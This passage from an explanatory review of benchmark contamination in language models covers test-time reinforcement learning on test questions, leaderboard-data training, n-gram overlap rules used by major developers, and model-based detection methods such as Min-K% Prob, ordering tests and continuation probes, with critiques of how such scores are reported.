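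Wu and colleagues then trained the models with *spurious rewards*, which carry no information about the right answer or point away from it. One reward was random, and another went to responses that matched a popular wrong answer. Both noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, but they had little effect on Llama or made it worse. They also generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, Qwen improved steadily only when the rewards were correct.

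Random rewards can help because GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is above any possible probability, so only the lower limit has any effect. Random updates therefore tend to make probable tokens even more probable. If the model has memorised an answer, the tokens in it are already probable, so training makes the model more likely to give that answer.

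Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the gains from spurious rewards. However, their arithmetic problems are not only new but also differ from MATH-500 in having long decimal answers, and the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses. They also didn't test TTRL's reward, which is usually more informative than a random one.

Two results suggest that TTRL doesn't depend on memorised answers. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 15 points on MATH-500, which that model had hardly memorised. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it also raised the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's score on AIME 2025 from 6.1% to 17.4%. Wu and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-7B couldn't complete any AIME 2025 problem when given the first 60% of it. The AIME gain is only about three questions, but another team found a similar one, from 6.4% to 15.6%. Memory probably contributes to the Qwen2.5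 models' gains on MATH-500, but nobody has measured how much.

### When the majority is wrong

Wang and colleagues split the errors in pseudo-labels into two kinds. *Majority bias* means that the model's most probable answer is wrong, so voting would select it even with unlimited responses. *Sampling variation* means that voting over the sampled responses selects an answer other than the model's most probable one.

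They work out the case of a question with two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a single response is right and $m$ the number of responses. The probability $V$ that the sampled majority differs from the model's most probable answer satisfies

$$V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

The pseudo-label is wrong with probability $V$ if $\rho$ is above one half and $1 - V$ if $\rho$ is below it. At $\rho = 0.6$, a vote among 15 responses is wrong about 21% of the time and a vote among 65 about 5%. At $\rho = 0.4$, the same votes are wrong about 79% and 95% of the time. More responses therefore help on questions the model usually gets right and hurt on those it usually gets wrong. With many possible answers, the right one can win with far less than half the votes, but majority bias remains, and the developer can't detect it without the gold answers.

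Wang et al. trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, where almost all its majority answers were wrong. Because of majority bias, its responses came to agree with each other almost completely and its accuracy fell to zero. He et al. had seen a similar decline on the large training set, where even their most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps, but they considered training on small test sets safe.

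Failures of this kind are fairly common in weaker models. Across five instruction-tuned models and six benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found that TTRL raised the score in 23 of 30 cases, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's score fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

A model can stop solving some questions it used to solve, even when its overall score rises. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual questions through training. Across three models and two benchmarks, 44.5% of questions were solved both before and after training. They classified 21.6% as degraded and only 0.7% as learned. Early in training, the right answer is often still in contention, and the majority answer changes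 from step to step. Once the majority answer is consistently wrong, the right one rarely returns.

The ratio of 31 to 1 is partly due to the definitions of "learned" and "degraded." A question counts as learned only if its share of right responses rose from under 15% to at least 50%, but it counts as degraded if the share began at 50% or more and fell by over 20 points. A question that went from 20% to 90%, for example, is in neither group.

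The most dramatic figures are hard to believe. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama on MATH-500, Lin and colleagues classify 53.8% of questions as degraded, with an average loss of 63 points, and 36.4% as wrong throughout. That means at most about a third of its responses could have been right by the end, yet they report that its score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Their figures for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B are more plausible, with 13.8% of questions degraded, 0.6% learned and a score that rose from 77.2% to 81.0%.

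Voting causes a different loss on problems with several valid answers. In *MS-TTRL*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to find as many valid solutions as possible to each problem. In a task about reconstructing three-dimensional structures, a Qwen3 model trained with TTRL found 9% of the valid solutions, while a model trained with correctness labels and a bonus for rare solutions found 55%. In several such settings, nearly all of the TTRL model's answers were valid, but it had come to give mostly the same answer to each problem, a loss that an accuracy score would not show.

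### Leaderboard prompts with another model's answers

Some tests, such as Chatbot Arena, have no answer key to leak. On this public leaderboard, users submit a prompt, compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A developer can collect such prompts and train a model on them with responses from a stronger model. These responses can add knowledge, written reasoning and a style that voters like, whereas a model's own majority vote is limited by what the model can already do. Dubey cites Gemma 2 as an example of deliberate training on prompts from LMSYS, the group that started Chatbot Arena.

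In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also estimate that Google and OpenAI have each received about a fifth of all arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained to its organisers.

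Like Olmo 3's gain on MuSR, this gain may come from practice and carry over to new prompts of the same kind. Singh and colleagues call it overfitting to the arena because people treat an arena rank as a measure of general quality.

### How to report such a score

An honest report would describe the training alongside the score. For the best-known TTRL result, it could read: "Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 12.9% on AIME 2024 before training and 40.2% after 80 passes over the test's 30 questions, using its own majority-vote answers instead of gold answers." It would also give the original model's majority-vote score and its score with a suitable prompt format, since neither requires training on the test. If a separate copy of the model produced each benchmark score, the report should say so and not present the average of those scores as one model's score.

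The report should also explain when training stopped. Wang and colleagues always scored the final version, because a developer without the answer key can't tell when accuracy has begun to fall. A developer who scores several versions on the test and reports the best one has used the answer key to choose it.

To show how much training on test questions inflates the score, the developer could train on half of the questions and report the score on each half. For leaderboards, the developer could disclose how many of the leaderboard's prompts were in the training data and which model wrote the responses.

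Without these details, readers will compare the score with those of models that never trained on the test. Zuo and colleagues make this comparison with models trained on thousands or millions of labelled problems, and concede that it seems unfair because the set-ups differ. The fair comparison is with other methods that were also given the questions in advance. It is also the relevant comparison for someone who only needs those 30 problems solved, as in RAFT's argument about real jobs.

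## Searching training data for benchmark text

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew what had leaked because they had added it to the training data themselves. For an ordinary model, the most direct way to find out is to search the training data for the benchmark's text. This can reveal that a question leaked, but often not whether the answer leaked too, because many developers have searched for the whole item at once or left the answer out of the search.

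### How an overlap match works

An *overlap match* is a search for strings that a benchmark item shares with a training document. The strings are usually *n-grams*, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens.

One ARC-Easy question explains that people in colonial America stored ice in ice houses and insulated it with hay, and asks which material would work best today. The question is 64 words long, and the gold answer is "foam blocks". An overlap match on this item has four steps:

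1. The program converts the item and the training data to lower case and removes punctuation, so that differences in formatting don't hide a match.
2. It cuts the item into overlapping n-grams. An item of $W$ words contains $W - n + 1$ of them, so the question and answer together, at 66 words, contain 59 runs of eight words.
3. It looks for each n-gram in the training data.
4. It calculates the share of n-grams it found and flags the item if that share reaches a threshold.

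Bordt and colleagues found this question in FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. The page contains the question word for word and lists four options, including foam blocks, but doesn't mark the correct one. Of the 59 n-grams, 57 lie entirely within the question, so they match. The other two extend into the answer and don't match, because on the page the first option follows the question. The item therefore scores 57 out of 59, or 97%.

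It would also score 97% if the page had an answer key at the bottom that read "1. B". Searching for the answer alone wouldn't help, since "foam blocks" must appear on many pages that have nothing to do with the test.

### The rules that developers have used

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes a rule that many later developers adapted. OpenAI called a benchmark item "dirty" if at least one n-gram in it matched the training data. It set the n-gram length separately for each benchmark, usually between eight and 13 words. It did not specify which parts of an item it searched, but they evidently included reading passages, where many of the matches occurred. Contamination rates were similar for validation and test sets even though some test sets had no labels, which suggests that answers contributed little to the matches.

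OpenAI had also tried to remove leaked text before training. It cut out each matching run of 13 words and a 200-character window around it, which would often have removed a nearby answer too. A bug made this step fail on long documents such as books, and OpenAI could not afford to train the model again.

Google's rule for PaLM (2022) was stricter. It flagged an item only if at least 70% of the item's eight-word runs appeared in the training data, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024). Google searched the question, prompt or target text, so a flag doesn't show which of them leaked.

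*Llama 2* (2023) counts a token as contaminated if it belongs to a run of more than 10 tokens that appears in both the benchmark item and the training data. The two copies of the run may differ in up to four places. Meta searched for each item as formatted for the model. Li notes that implementation details remain unclear and that Meta reported results for only two of more than 20 benchmarks.

For GPT-4, OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each test item and searched the training data for an exact match to any of them. According to an appendix of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the strings came from the question and context but not the answer, and in some cases the options were left out too. GPT-4's contamination rates therefore measure how many questions leaked, whether or not the answers leaked too. The search flagged more than 20% of the questions on nine of 34 exams.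 Li points out that OpenAI searched only the pretraining data, not the fine-tuning data.

| Model | What counts as a match | When the rule flags an item | Parts searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | A run of 8 to 13 words | One match | Not listed, but included passages |
| PaLM | A run of 8 words | 70% of the item's runs match | Question, prompt or target |
| Llama 2 | A run of more than 10 tokens, with up to 4 mismatches | Under 20% of tokens is "clean", over 80% is "dirty" | The item as written out for the model |
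| GPT-4 | A string of 50 characters | One match among three random strings | Question and context, no answer |

All four rules would flag the ice-house question.

Such agreement is unusual. Jiang and colleagues adapted two of the rules to flag training documents instead of test items. With a 70% threshold and runs of six, the Llama 2 rule flagged 76% of the training data for overlap with SQuAD. The PaLM rule flagged less than 0.04%, even with runs of four.

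*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* compares four rules for matching benchmark items to training data by the score gains they reveal. The researchers searched for items from 13 benchmarks in the training data of seven models. For multiple-choice items, they joined the correct option to the question, so a match could come from the question or the answer. Three rules, similar to those used for GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 2, added up all the matching pieces of an item. The fourth rule, which was new, counted only the longest matching piece.

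Under the new rule, 54 combinations of model and benchmark showed a significant gain, against 33 to 37 under the other rules. Counting all the fragments can make an item look contaminated when they come from unrelated documents. This especially affects mathematics problems, which contain stock phrases such as "a mosaic with chips of".

For each model and benchmark, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest value of

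$$z = \frac{\text{score on all items} - \text{score on clean items}}{\sigma / \sqrt{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of clean items and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores on the full benchmark. Meta did something similar for Llama 3, varying the threshold to find the largest gain. This screens out matches that don't matter, but the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too large. It also changes the meaning of the contamination rate. If a question leaked without its answer and the model gained nothing, the method treats the match as a false positive, even though the question was in the training data.

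With these thresholds, the estimated gains for the largest Llama 1 model were 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and 18 on HumanEval. For two other benchmarks, COPA and SIQA, the rules flagged up to about half the items, but the estimated gains were not significant.

### Audits that separate questions from answers

Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for benchmark inputs and answers separately. They required an exact match for a whole input or answer, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

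| Text searched for | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs alone | 1.8% (QNLI questions) | 53.6% (QNLI sentences) |
| Gold summaries and other target texts | 1.9% (long summaries of Reddit posts) | 24.9% (short summaries of Reddit posts) |
| Statements with the answer filled in | 4.6% (LAMA T-REx) | 5.7% (LAMA Google-RE) |

Dodge and colleagues discuss the last two rows under input-and-label contamination, but the second row gives a rate for answers alone. The third row, which covers LAMA, comes closest to a rate for questions with answers. LAMA tests factual knowledge with fill-in-the-blank statements, and Dodge and colleagues searched for the completed statements, so every match contains both the question and the answer.

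The rates also depend on text length. Long summaries matched less often than short ones, as expected when every word has to be the same.

*Koala* (2023), which describes a search index for training data, measures how much that data overlaps with the answers to PIQA and OpenBookQA. PIQA's answers had more overlap, and large models also scored higher on PIQA, at about 80% against 57% on OpenBookQA. The researchers suggest that the overlap and the scores are connected. But the difference in scores is weak evidence for this, because guessing alone gets half of PIQA's two-option questions right and only a quarter of OpenBookQA's four-option ones.

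Li's audit covers six multiple-choice benchmarks and doesn't require access to any developer's data. Li joined each question to its correct answer, searched for the combined text with Bing, and checked whether the matching page was in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. A page counted as a match if it contained roughly three quarters of the query's wording, allowing for some different word forms and inserted phrases. Li then separated the matches that contained the answer from those that didn't.

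| Benchmark | Items | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | 1,346 | 5.1% | 40.6% |
| MMLU | 13,987 | 4.8% | 24.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 4.5% | 24.1% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.4% | 12.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 0.0% | 1.1% |

The question-only rates are probably too low for benchmarks with long answers, because a page with only the question can't reach the threshold if the answer makes up more than about a quarter of the query. This may explain why HellaSwag, where each answer is the ending of a short text, has so few question-only matches.

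Li compared 15 models' scores on clean and leaked MMLU items. All 15 scored lower on items whose questions had leaked without their answers than on clean items, by 10.5 points on average. On items that had leaked with their answers, the models scored between 2.1 points lower and 2.8 points higher than on clean items, and 0.2 points higher on average.

Training on a question is very unlikely to make a model 10 points worse at answering it. Li suggests that these items are harder, since nobody had posted a solution online. Li also concludes that question-only leaks don't inflate scores, which fits the training experiments. But this comparison can't establish that, because a large difference in difficulty could hide a few points of inflation. The other benchmarks had too few question-only items to test.

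### Matches that reveal no answer

OpenAI's rule marked more than 90% of the items in three of GPT-3's reading-comprehension benchmarks (QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP) as dirty. When OpenAI inspected the matches, it found the source passages, which the evaluation gives the model anyway, but none of the question-answer pairs.

The rule also flagged a quarter of the items in a German-English translation test. Each match was in one language only, without a translation, and most were snippets of news. Kocyigit and colleagues found in their experiments that leaks of this kind had little effect on translation scores.

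Bordt and colleagues found the same pattern when they searched 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu for the longest string shared with each of 44,000 benchmark questions. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, had some of the highest overlap, but many of the matches were in the passages, which do not include the yes-or-no answers.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. About a fifth of the photos in Country211, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell where a photo was taken, were also in CLIP's training data. The overlap raised accuracy by only about 0.2 points, perhaps because the captions often didn't mention the location.

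Other matches do include the answer. In *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French-English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) identified an educational website that had published many of MMLU's electrical engineering questions with answers and explanations. The site's content is in DCLM, a collection of web pages used to pretrain the open model OLMo 2.

Godey and colleagues then searched for MMLU questions without their answers. They found 24% of the questions in OLMo 2's training data and 1% in that of its predecessor, OLMo 1. These figures are rough because the search missed some web copies that were formatted differently, and a question like "Which of the following statements is true?" matches pages unrelated to MMLU.

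The software that selects web pages for training may explain part of the increase. Developers often use a *quality classifier*, a small model that scores each page, and keep only the pages with the highest scores. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark items, with their answers, among 99,965 ordinary web pages and ran four classifiers on the full set. DCLM's classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. A developer who kept only that 5% would make such items about 20 times as common in the training data.

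This classifier was trained to prefer instruction data and popular posts from a forum where people explain things simply, both of which resemble solved exam questions. That could be one reason Xu and colleagues found answers beside a larger share of leaked questions in DCLM's filtered pages than in a raw crawl. However, Godey and colleagues tested only items with answers, so it isn't known whether the classifier gives lower scores to questions without answers.

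Godey and colleagues decided not to remove benchmark text from their training data. They expected readers to compare their models with others whose developers hadn't disclosed their data or hadn't cleaned it thoroughly, and they weren't sure that removing the benchmark text was in their interest.

### Why comparing clean and dirty items can mislead

Estimated performance gain is a fair measure of score inflation only if the clean and dirty items are equally difficult. Suppose that, without any leak, the model would score $p_d$ on the dirty items and $p_c$ on the clean ones. If it recalls the answers to a share $r$ of the dirty items, and dirty items make up a share $c$ of the benchmark, then

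$$\text{score on all items} - \text{score on clean items} = c\,\big[(p_d - p_c) + r\,(1 - p_d)\big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the difference in difficulty, and the second is the effect of recall. The inflation formula used earlier is the special case where $p_d = p_c$.

GPT-3 scored 89.9% on the dirty PIQA items, which made up 29% of the benchmark, and 79.3% on the clean ones. If the two groups were equally difficult, GPT-3 must have recalled about half of the answers it would otherwise have missed. But if the dirty items were easy enough to explain the 10.6-point difference, it may not have recalled any. OpenAI suspected the second explanation because a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar difference. PIQA's writers had copied some items from web pages, and those may be easier. OpenAI couldn't prove this, so it marked the PIQA result with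 an asterisk.

On DROP, GPT-3 scored 37.0 on dirty items and 29.5 on clean ones, although only the passages had leaked. OpenAI attributes the difference to the few clean items being slightly different in kind. On QuAC, only 38 of the 7,353 items were clean, and GPT-3 scored almost 10 points higher on them than on the dirty ones.

Comparing models can help show whether a model does better on leaked questions because it trained on them or because they are easier, since easier questions should raise every model's score. Godey and colleagues tested 10 models on the MMLU questions they had found in OLMo 2's data. All of them scored higher on these than on the rest, by 3.8 to 8.5 points. OLMo 2's difference was 6.2 points, in the middle of the range, so these results give no sign that it gained more than the others. But the other models had probably trained on some of these questions too, because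 leaked questions spread across the web.

For HellaSwag, Godey and colleagues searched for the correct ending as well as the sentence before it. They limited this search to items from WikiHow, a website of how-to guides, and found 19% of them in OLMo 2's data. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 4.3 points higher on the matched items than on WikiHow items overall, while seven other models averaged 1.6 points higher. The extra 2.7 points could come from leaked answers, though this is only one comparison with one small model.

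Li's results on C-Eval allow a similar check, because some of the models had been trained mainly on English and were unlikely to have learned much from Chinese exam pages. Yi 6B, a multilingual model, scored 14 points higher on items that had leaked with their answers than on clean ones, and two other multilingual models scored 4 and 7 points higher. Among the mainly English models, Llama 2 7B scored 2 points higher and Mistral 7B scored 1 point lower. This suggests that a difference in difficulty alone doesn't explain Yi's higher score on the leaked items. But Llama 2 got only 31% of the clean items right, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that weak might not do much better on easier questions.

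### Reworded copies

Overlap matching can also miss a leak. *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (2023) criticises the method for finding only exact runs of words. Changing the 13th, 26th, 39th and 52nd words of the 64-word ice-house question would leave no run of 13 words intact. Breaking up every run of eight words would take eight changes.

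Shorter n-grams catch more of these copies but also produce more false matches on common phrases. Meta's allowance for mismatches helps catch lightly edited copies, probably including the version with four changed words. Li's looser measure of similarity has the same purpose. Neither is likely to catch a question that someone has translated or completely rewritten.

A search of GPT-3's training data found 132 items from the Winograd test, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Their format differed from the one OpenAI used for evaluation, but enough of the wording was the same for the search to find them. Spiesberger and colleagues wrote new MuSR stories that kept the structure of the test problems but not their text. Training on these stories helped Olmo 3 as much as training on exact copies did, but a string search would probably have missed them.

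## Testing finished models for memorised questions and answers

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for benchmark text, but they can test the finished model. Some tests measure how familiar the text of an item is to the model. Others check whether the model gives the gold answer when it has no legitimate way to work it out. A model that trained on questions without answers can test positive on several of these tests.

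| Test | Positive result | Could question-only exposure cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The model predicts an item's text unusually well | Yes |
| Item order | The model predicts the items better in their published order than in a shuffled one | Yes |
| Continuation | The model writes out test items that were not in its input | Yes for questions, less easily for gold answers |
| Options without the question | The model picks the gold answer from the options alone | Only if the options bring back the question and the model can answer it |
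| Altered task | The model gives the old answer after a change has made it wrong | Only if the model treats the altered question as the original |
| New items | The model scores lower on new items than on old ones | Possibly, but so could several other things |

### How predictable the text is

Training a model on a text raises the probabilities it gives to the text's words, so the simplest test measures the model's loss on the item. But the loss also depends on how ordinary the text is. A plain sentence the model was not trained on can have a lower loss than a technical one from its training data.

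Min-K% Prob, which Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to reduce this problem by ignoring the easy tokens. It takes the $K$ per cent of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their log-probabilities:

$$\text{Min-}K\%(w) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $S$ is the set of those tokens. A new text usually contains a few words that the model considers very unlikely. Training on the text makes even those words more probable, so a high score suggests exposure.

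For an item with a 60-token question and a one-letter answer, $K = 20$ selects the 12 least probable tokens. An answer with a loss of 2 bits probably isn't among them, because some words in the question will have much higher losses. The score would then depend only on the question's tokens. A tester could measure the answer's probability separately, but that probability will also be high if the model knows the subject.

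*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on 13 models with public training data. It measured how often each method scored a dataset from the training data higher than an unseen one. The result was 75.7% for average loss and 78.5% for Min-K% Prob, compared with 50% for guessing.

Their own method, CoDeC, gave 99.9%. It measures how well the model predicts an item with and without another item from the same dataset in the prompt. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra item usually helps by showing the format and style. If the model trained on the dataset, the extra item adds little and can disrupt its recall. The CoDeC score is the share of items that become harder to predict when the extra item is included. The 99.9% result may not carry over fully to benchmarks, because the unseen datasets were all newer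 than the models and often differed in kind from the training data.

CoDeC scores also rise when a model has trained on similar text. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was high even on MMLU questions it hadn't trained on. They consider this useful because it can show that a model has specialised in a benchmark's style. But a high score therefore can't establish that the test items leaked, let alone their answers.

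These methods require the probabilities of individual tokens, which many commercial services don't provide. A tester can instead hide part of an item and ask the model to fill it in. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* describes such a test of six models on 513 MMLU questions. The researchers hid one of the wrong options, told the model which option was correct and asked for the missing text. On average, the models reproduced it exactly 14.2% of the time. In a second test, the models supplied a missing word from the question 47.4% of the time.

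Reproducing a wrong option can show that a model is familiar with the question's text, but not that it knows the answer from memory. The model may also have guessed well, since options often follow a pattern such as 10, 20, 30 and 40, and context often makes a missing word obvious. The researchers' claim that 72.5% of the questions triggered signs of memorisation is therefore much too strong. The figure also includes any response that shares at least half its words with the hidden option. By that measure, DeepSeek-R1 had the best recall of all six models, at 76.6%, yet it never reproduced an option or a word exactly. This is more likely due to the format of its responses than to an unusual kind of memory.

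### Whether the model knows the order of the items

Benchmark files list their items in a fixed order, which is often arbitrary. When it is, a model that has never seen the file should not predict the items better in that order than in any other. If it does, it probably trained on the file. Oren, Meister and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* (2023).

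In the simplest version, the tester joins the items into one long text in their published order, $X$, and calculates its log-probability. The tester then does the same for $m$ random orders, $X_1, \dots, X_m$. The p-value is

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of } X_j \text{ with } \log p(X_j) \ge \log p(X)}{1 + m}.$$

If only one of 99 random orders is at least as probable as the published one, the p-value is 2/100, or 0.02. For larger benchmarks, the tester divides the file into sections, compares the published order with random orders in each, and tests whether the average difference is above zero.

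The test compares different orders of the same items, so unlike the likelihood methods, it isn't affected by how easy the items are to predict. But it requires the published order to be arbitrary. If a file groups questions by topic, a model may predict them better in that order without having trained on them. The test can also miss leaks. If web pages quote only the Milky Way question, a model trained on many of them still won't learn which item comes next, so the test won't detect the leak.

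Dubey checked whether the test also detects training on questions without answers. Dubey trained one version of Mistral 7B on 500 test texts from AG News and another on 500 other texts from the same dataset, both without the labels. The training texts were joined in groups of eight, which gave each model a chance to learn which texts appeared together.

Dubey then ran the ordering test on the test texts with their labels added. The p-value was 0.33 for the model trained on other texts and 0.015 for the one trained on the test texts. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the second result indicates contamination. But Dubey could not detect a difference in accuracy on this task between training on the test texts and training on the other texts, as in the main experiments.

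The test correctly detected that the model had seen the texts, and its result would be misleading only if read as evidence of an inflated score. Dubey concludes that detectors should distinguish leaked text from leaked labels, and that readers should interpret a positive result cautiously if the detector can't. The check was small, with one dataset and one model for each condition. Dubey also arranged the items to resemble the training sequences, which made the leak easier to detect than it would be for an outsider.

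### Letting the model continue the test

A model that writes out a test item it hasn't been shown in its prompt gives more direct evidence. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in four public base models, using 20 benchmarks. Base models have had pretraining but not the later training that turns them into assistants.

Evaluators usually give a base model a few solved examples and then a test question. The model answers and, unless stopped, continues in the same format with another question and answer. Evaluation programs normally cut the output off after the first answer, but Qin and colleagues let the models continue to a fixed length limit. They then compared each new question with the rest of the test set, excluding items already in the input.

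After answering one HumanEval problem, Baidu's model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems in the test set in order. It reproduced each description and reference solution word for word, including the misspelling "examble". After answering an OpenBookQA question, it wrote 15 more, of which 14 matched test items in full, including all the options and the correct answer.

Qin and colleagues counted matches at three levels. The first requires the whole question. The second also requires any options, passage or example tests that come with it. The third, which they used for their main results, adds the gold answer. They ignored differences in capitalisation and spacing but did not accept paraphrases or alternative solutions.

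| Model and benchmark | Question | With options, passage or example tests | With gold answer | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, HumanEval | 22.0% | 22.0% | 9.1% | 76.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5, HumanEval | 78.0% | 78.0% | 73.8% | 98.8% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash, HumanEval | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash, HumanEval+ | 98.8% | 98.8% | 6.1% | 84.8% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash, GPQA | 44.6% | 37.9% | 34.6% | 59.2% |
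| ERNIE-5.5-Flash, OpenBookQA | 89.0% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, WinoGrande | 14.8% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 84.0% |

The gap between the levels doesn't show how many questions leaked without answers. DeepSeek's model wrote out 36 of the 164 HumanEval questions, but only 15 of them with the reference solution. It may have trained on the other 21 without solutions or with solutions by other programmers, or it may have memorised the questions better than the solutions.

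A match at the third level doesn't always show that the answer leaked, either. A model that trained only on the questions could reproduce one from memory and then answer it correctly from its own knowledge. OpenBookQA is so easy for these models that they would nearly always get the answer right this way. ERNIE correctly answered almost every OpenBookQA question that it reproduced with its options, but it also got 98.6% of the whole benchmark right in the ordinary evaluation. The matches are strong evidence that the questions leaked but provide little evidence about whether the answers leaked too.

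GPQA is harder, so the answers are more informative. ERNIE reproduced 170 questions with all their options and answered 155 of them (91%) correctly, compared with its ordinary score of 59%. The difference suggests that many of the answers leaked too, although the memorised questions may also have been easier than average.

HumanEval gives the clearest evidence of leaked answers. There are many ways to write a correct program, so a model is unlikely to match the reference solution by chance unless the solution is very short. ERNIE reproduced 158 of the 164 reference solutions.

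### False matches and missed leaks

All four models appeared to reproduce between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, including the two that reproduced almost nothing from most other benchmarks. The likely cause is that WinoGrande's items come in pairs. One test sentence reads, "Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria so _ always got the easier cases." A model can change "easier" to "harder" and write the other item in the pair without having seen it. The solved examples in the prompt include both sentences from another pair, which shows the model how to do this. Qin and colleagues therefore say that these matches are not evidence of leakage.

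DROP may have a similar problem. Several of its items can share a passage, which is in the model's input. A model that repeats the passage and asks how many field goals a team scored could match another test item by chance. All four models reproduced about 2% to 3% of DROP with answers, and ERNIE had the lowest rate, which is hard to explain if the matches came from leaks.

For HumanEval+, looking only at the third level can lead to the opposite error, underestimating the leak. The benchmark uses the questions from HumanEval with many more tests, and its reference solutions can differ from the originals. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions but only 6.1% with the HumanEval+ solutions. However, it had memorised nearly all the original HumanEval solutions, and many of these probably pass the newer tests too. The question-level rate is therefore a better guide to exposure for HumanEval+,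 and the HumanEval results show which answers came with the questions.

The probe also misses leaks. It works best when a model has memorised a file in order, so that one item leads to the next, and items from scattered web pages aren't linked in this way. Qin and colleagues note that a rate of zero doesn't mean the training data was clean. The length limits also varied from 256 tokens for MMLU to 4,096 for GPQA, so the rates aren't comparable across benchmarks.

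### Why marking leaked items wrong is too harsh

To show how much each model's score depended on leaked items, Qin and colleagues calculated an *Anti-Hack score*, which counts every third-level match as wrong and still divides by the total number of items. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first place to last.

| Model | Original average | Anti-Hack average |
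|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2% | 68.6% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0% | 76.5% |

The Anti-Hack score assumes that a model would have failed every leaked item if it hadn't trained on it. If the share of matched items is $c$ and the model's accuracy on the rest is $a$, then

$$\text{Anti-Hack score} = (1 - c)\,a.$$

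The adjusted score counts every matched item as wrong, so even a perfect model can't score above $1 - c$, where $c$ is the share of items matched. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.66%, although it solved all six of the problems the probe hadn't matched. On OpenBookQA, its score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%, although it got 71 of the 73 unmatched items right. DeepSeek's model scored 95.8% on OpenBookQA without reproducing any item from it, so ERNIE could probably have done about as well without a leak.

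Accuracy on the unmatched items is a better estimate of what a model can do than accuracy on the whole benchmark. On GPQA, ERNIE got 147 of 293 unmatched items right, or 50%. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole benchmark, so ERNIE's apparent lead of 8 points or more may come entirely from leaked items. The estimate is still imperfect, because matched and unmatched items may differ in difficulty and some unmatched items may also have leaked.

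ERNIE wrote the correct answer to all 155 matched GPQA items in the probe but got only 118 of them right in the ordinary evaluation. A model seems to reproduce a memorised answer less reliably when it answers a single question than when it recites the file in order. This is another reason not to count every reproduced item as a point gained.

The Anti-Hack score can be wrong in other ways. More than a third of the small losses for DeepSeek's model and Hy3 come from WinoGrande, where the matches aren't evidence of a leak. For HumanEval+, the adjustment takes only 6 points from ERNIE, because most of the solutions ERNIE had memorised were the HumanEval versions. The score can show that a model's rank depends on items it can recite, but it doesn't estimate what the model would have scored without training on them.

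### Choosing an answer without the question

On multiple-choice benchmarks, a tester can test for memorised answers by showing the model only the options, without the question, and asking it to pick the correct one.

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, tried this with 17 open models and six benchmarks. They used base models because chat models may refuse to answer when there is no question. Most models did better than guessing. InternLM-2.5-7B picked the correct ending for 74.9% of HellaSwag items without the text that came before it, compared with 89.2% in the normal test.

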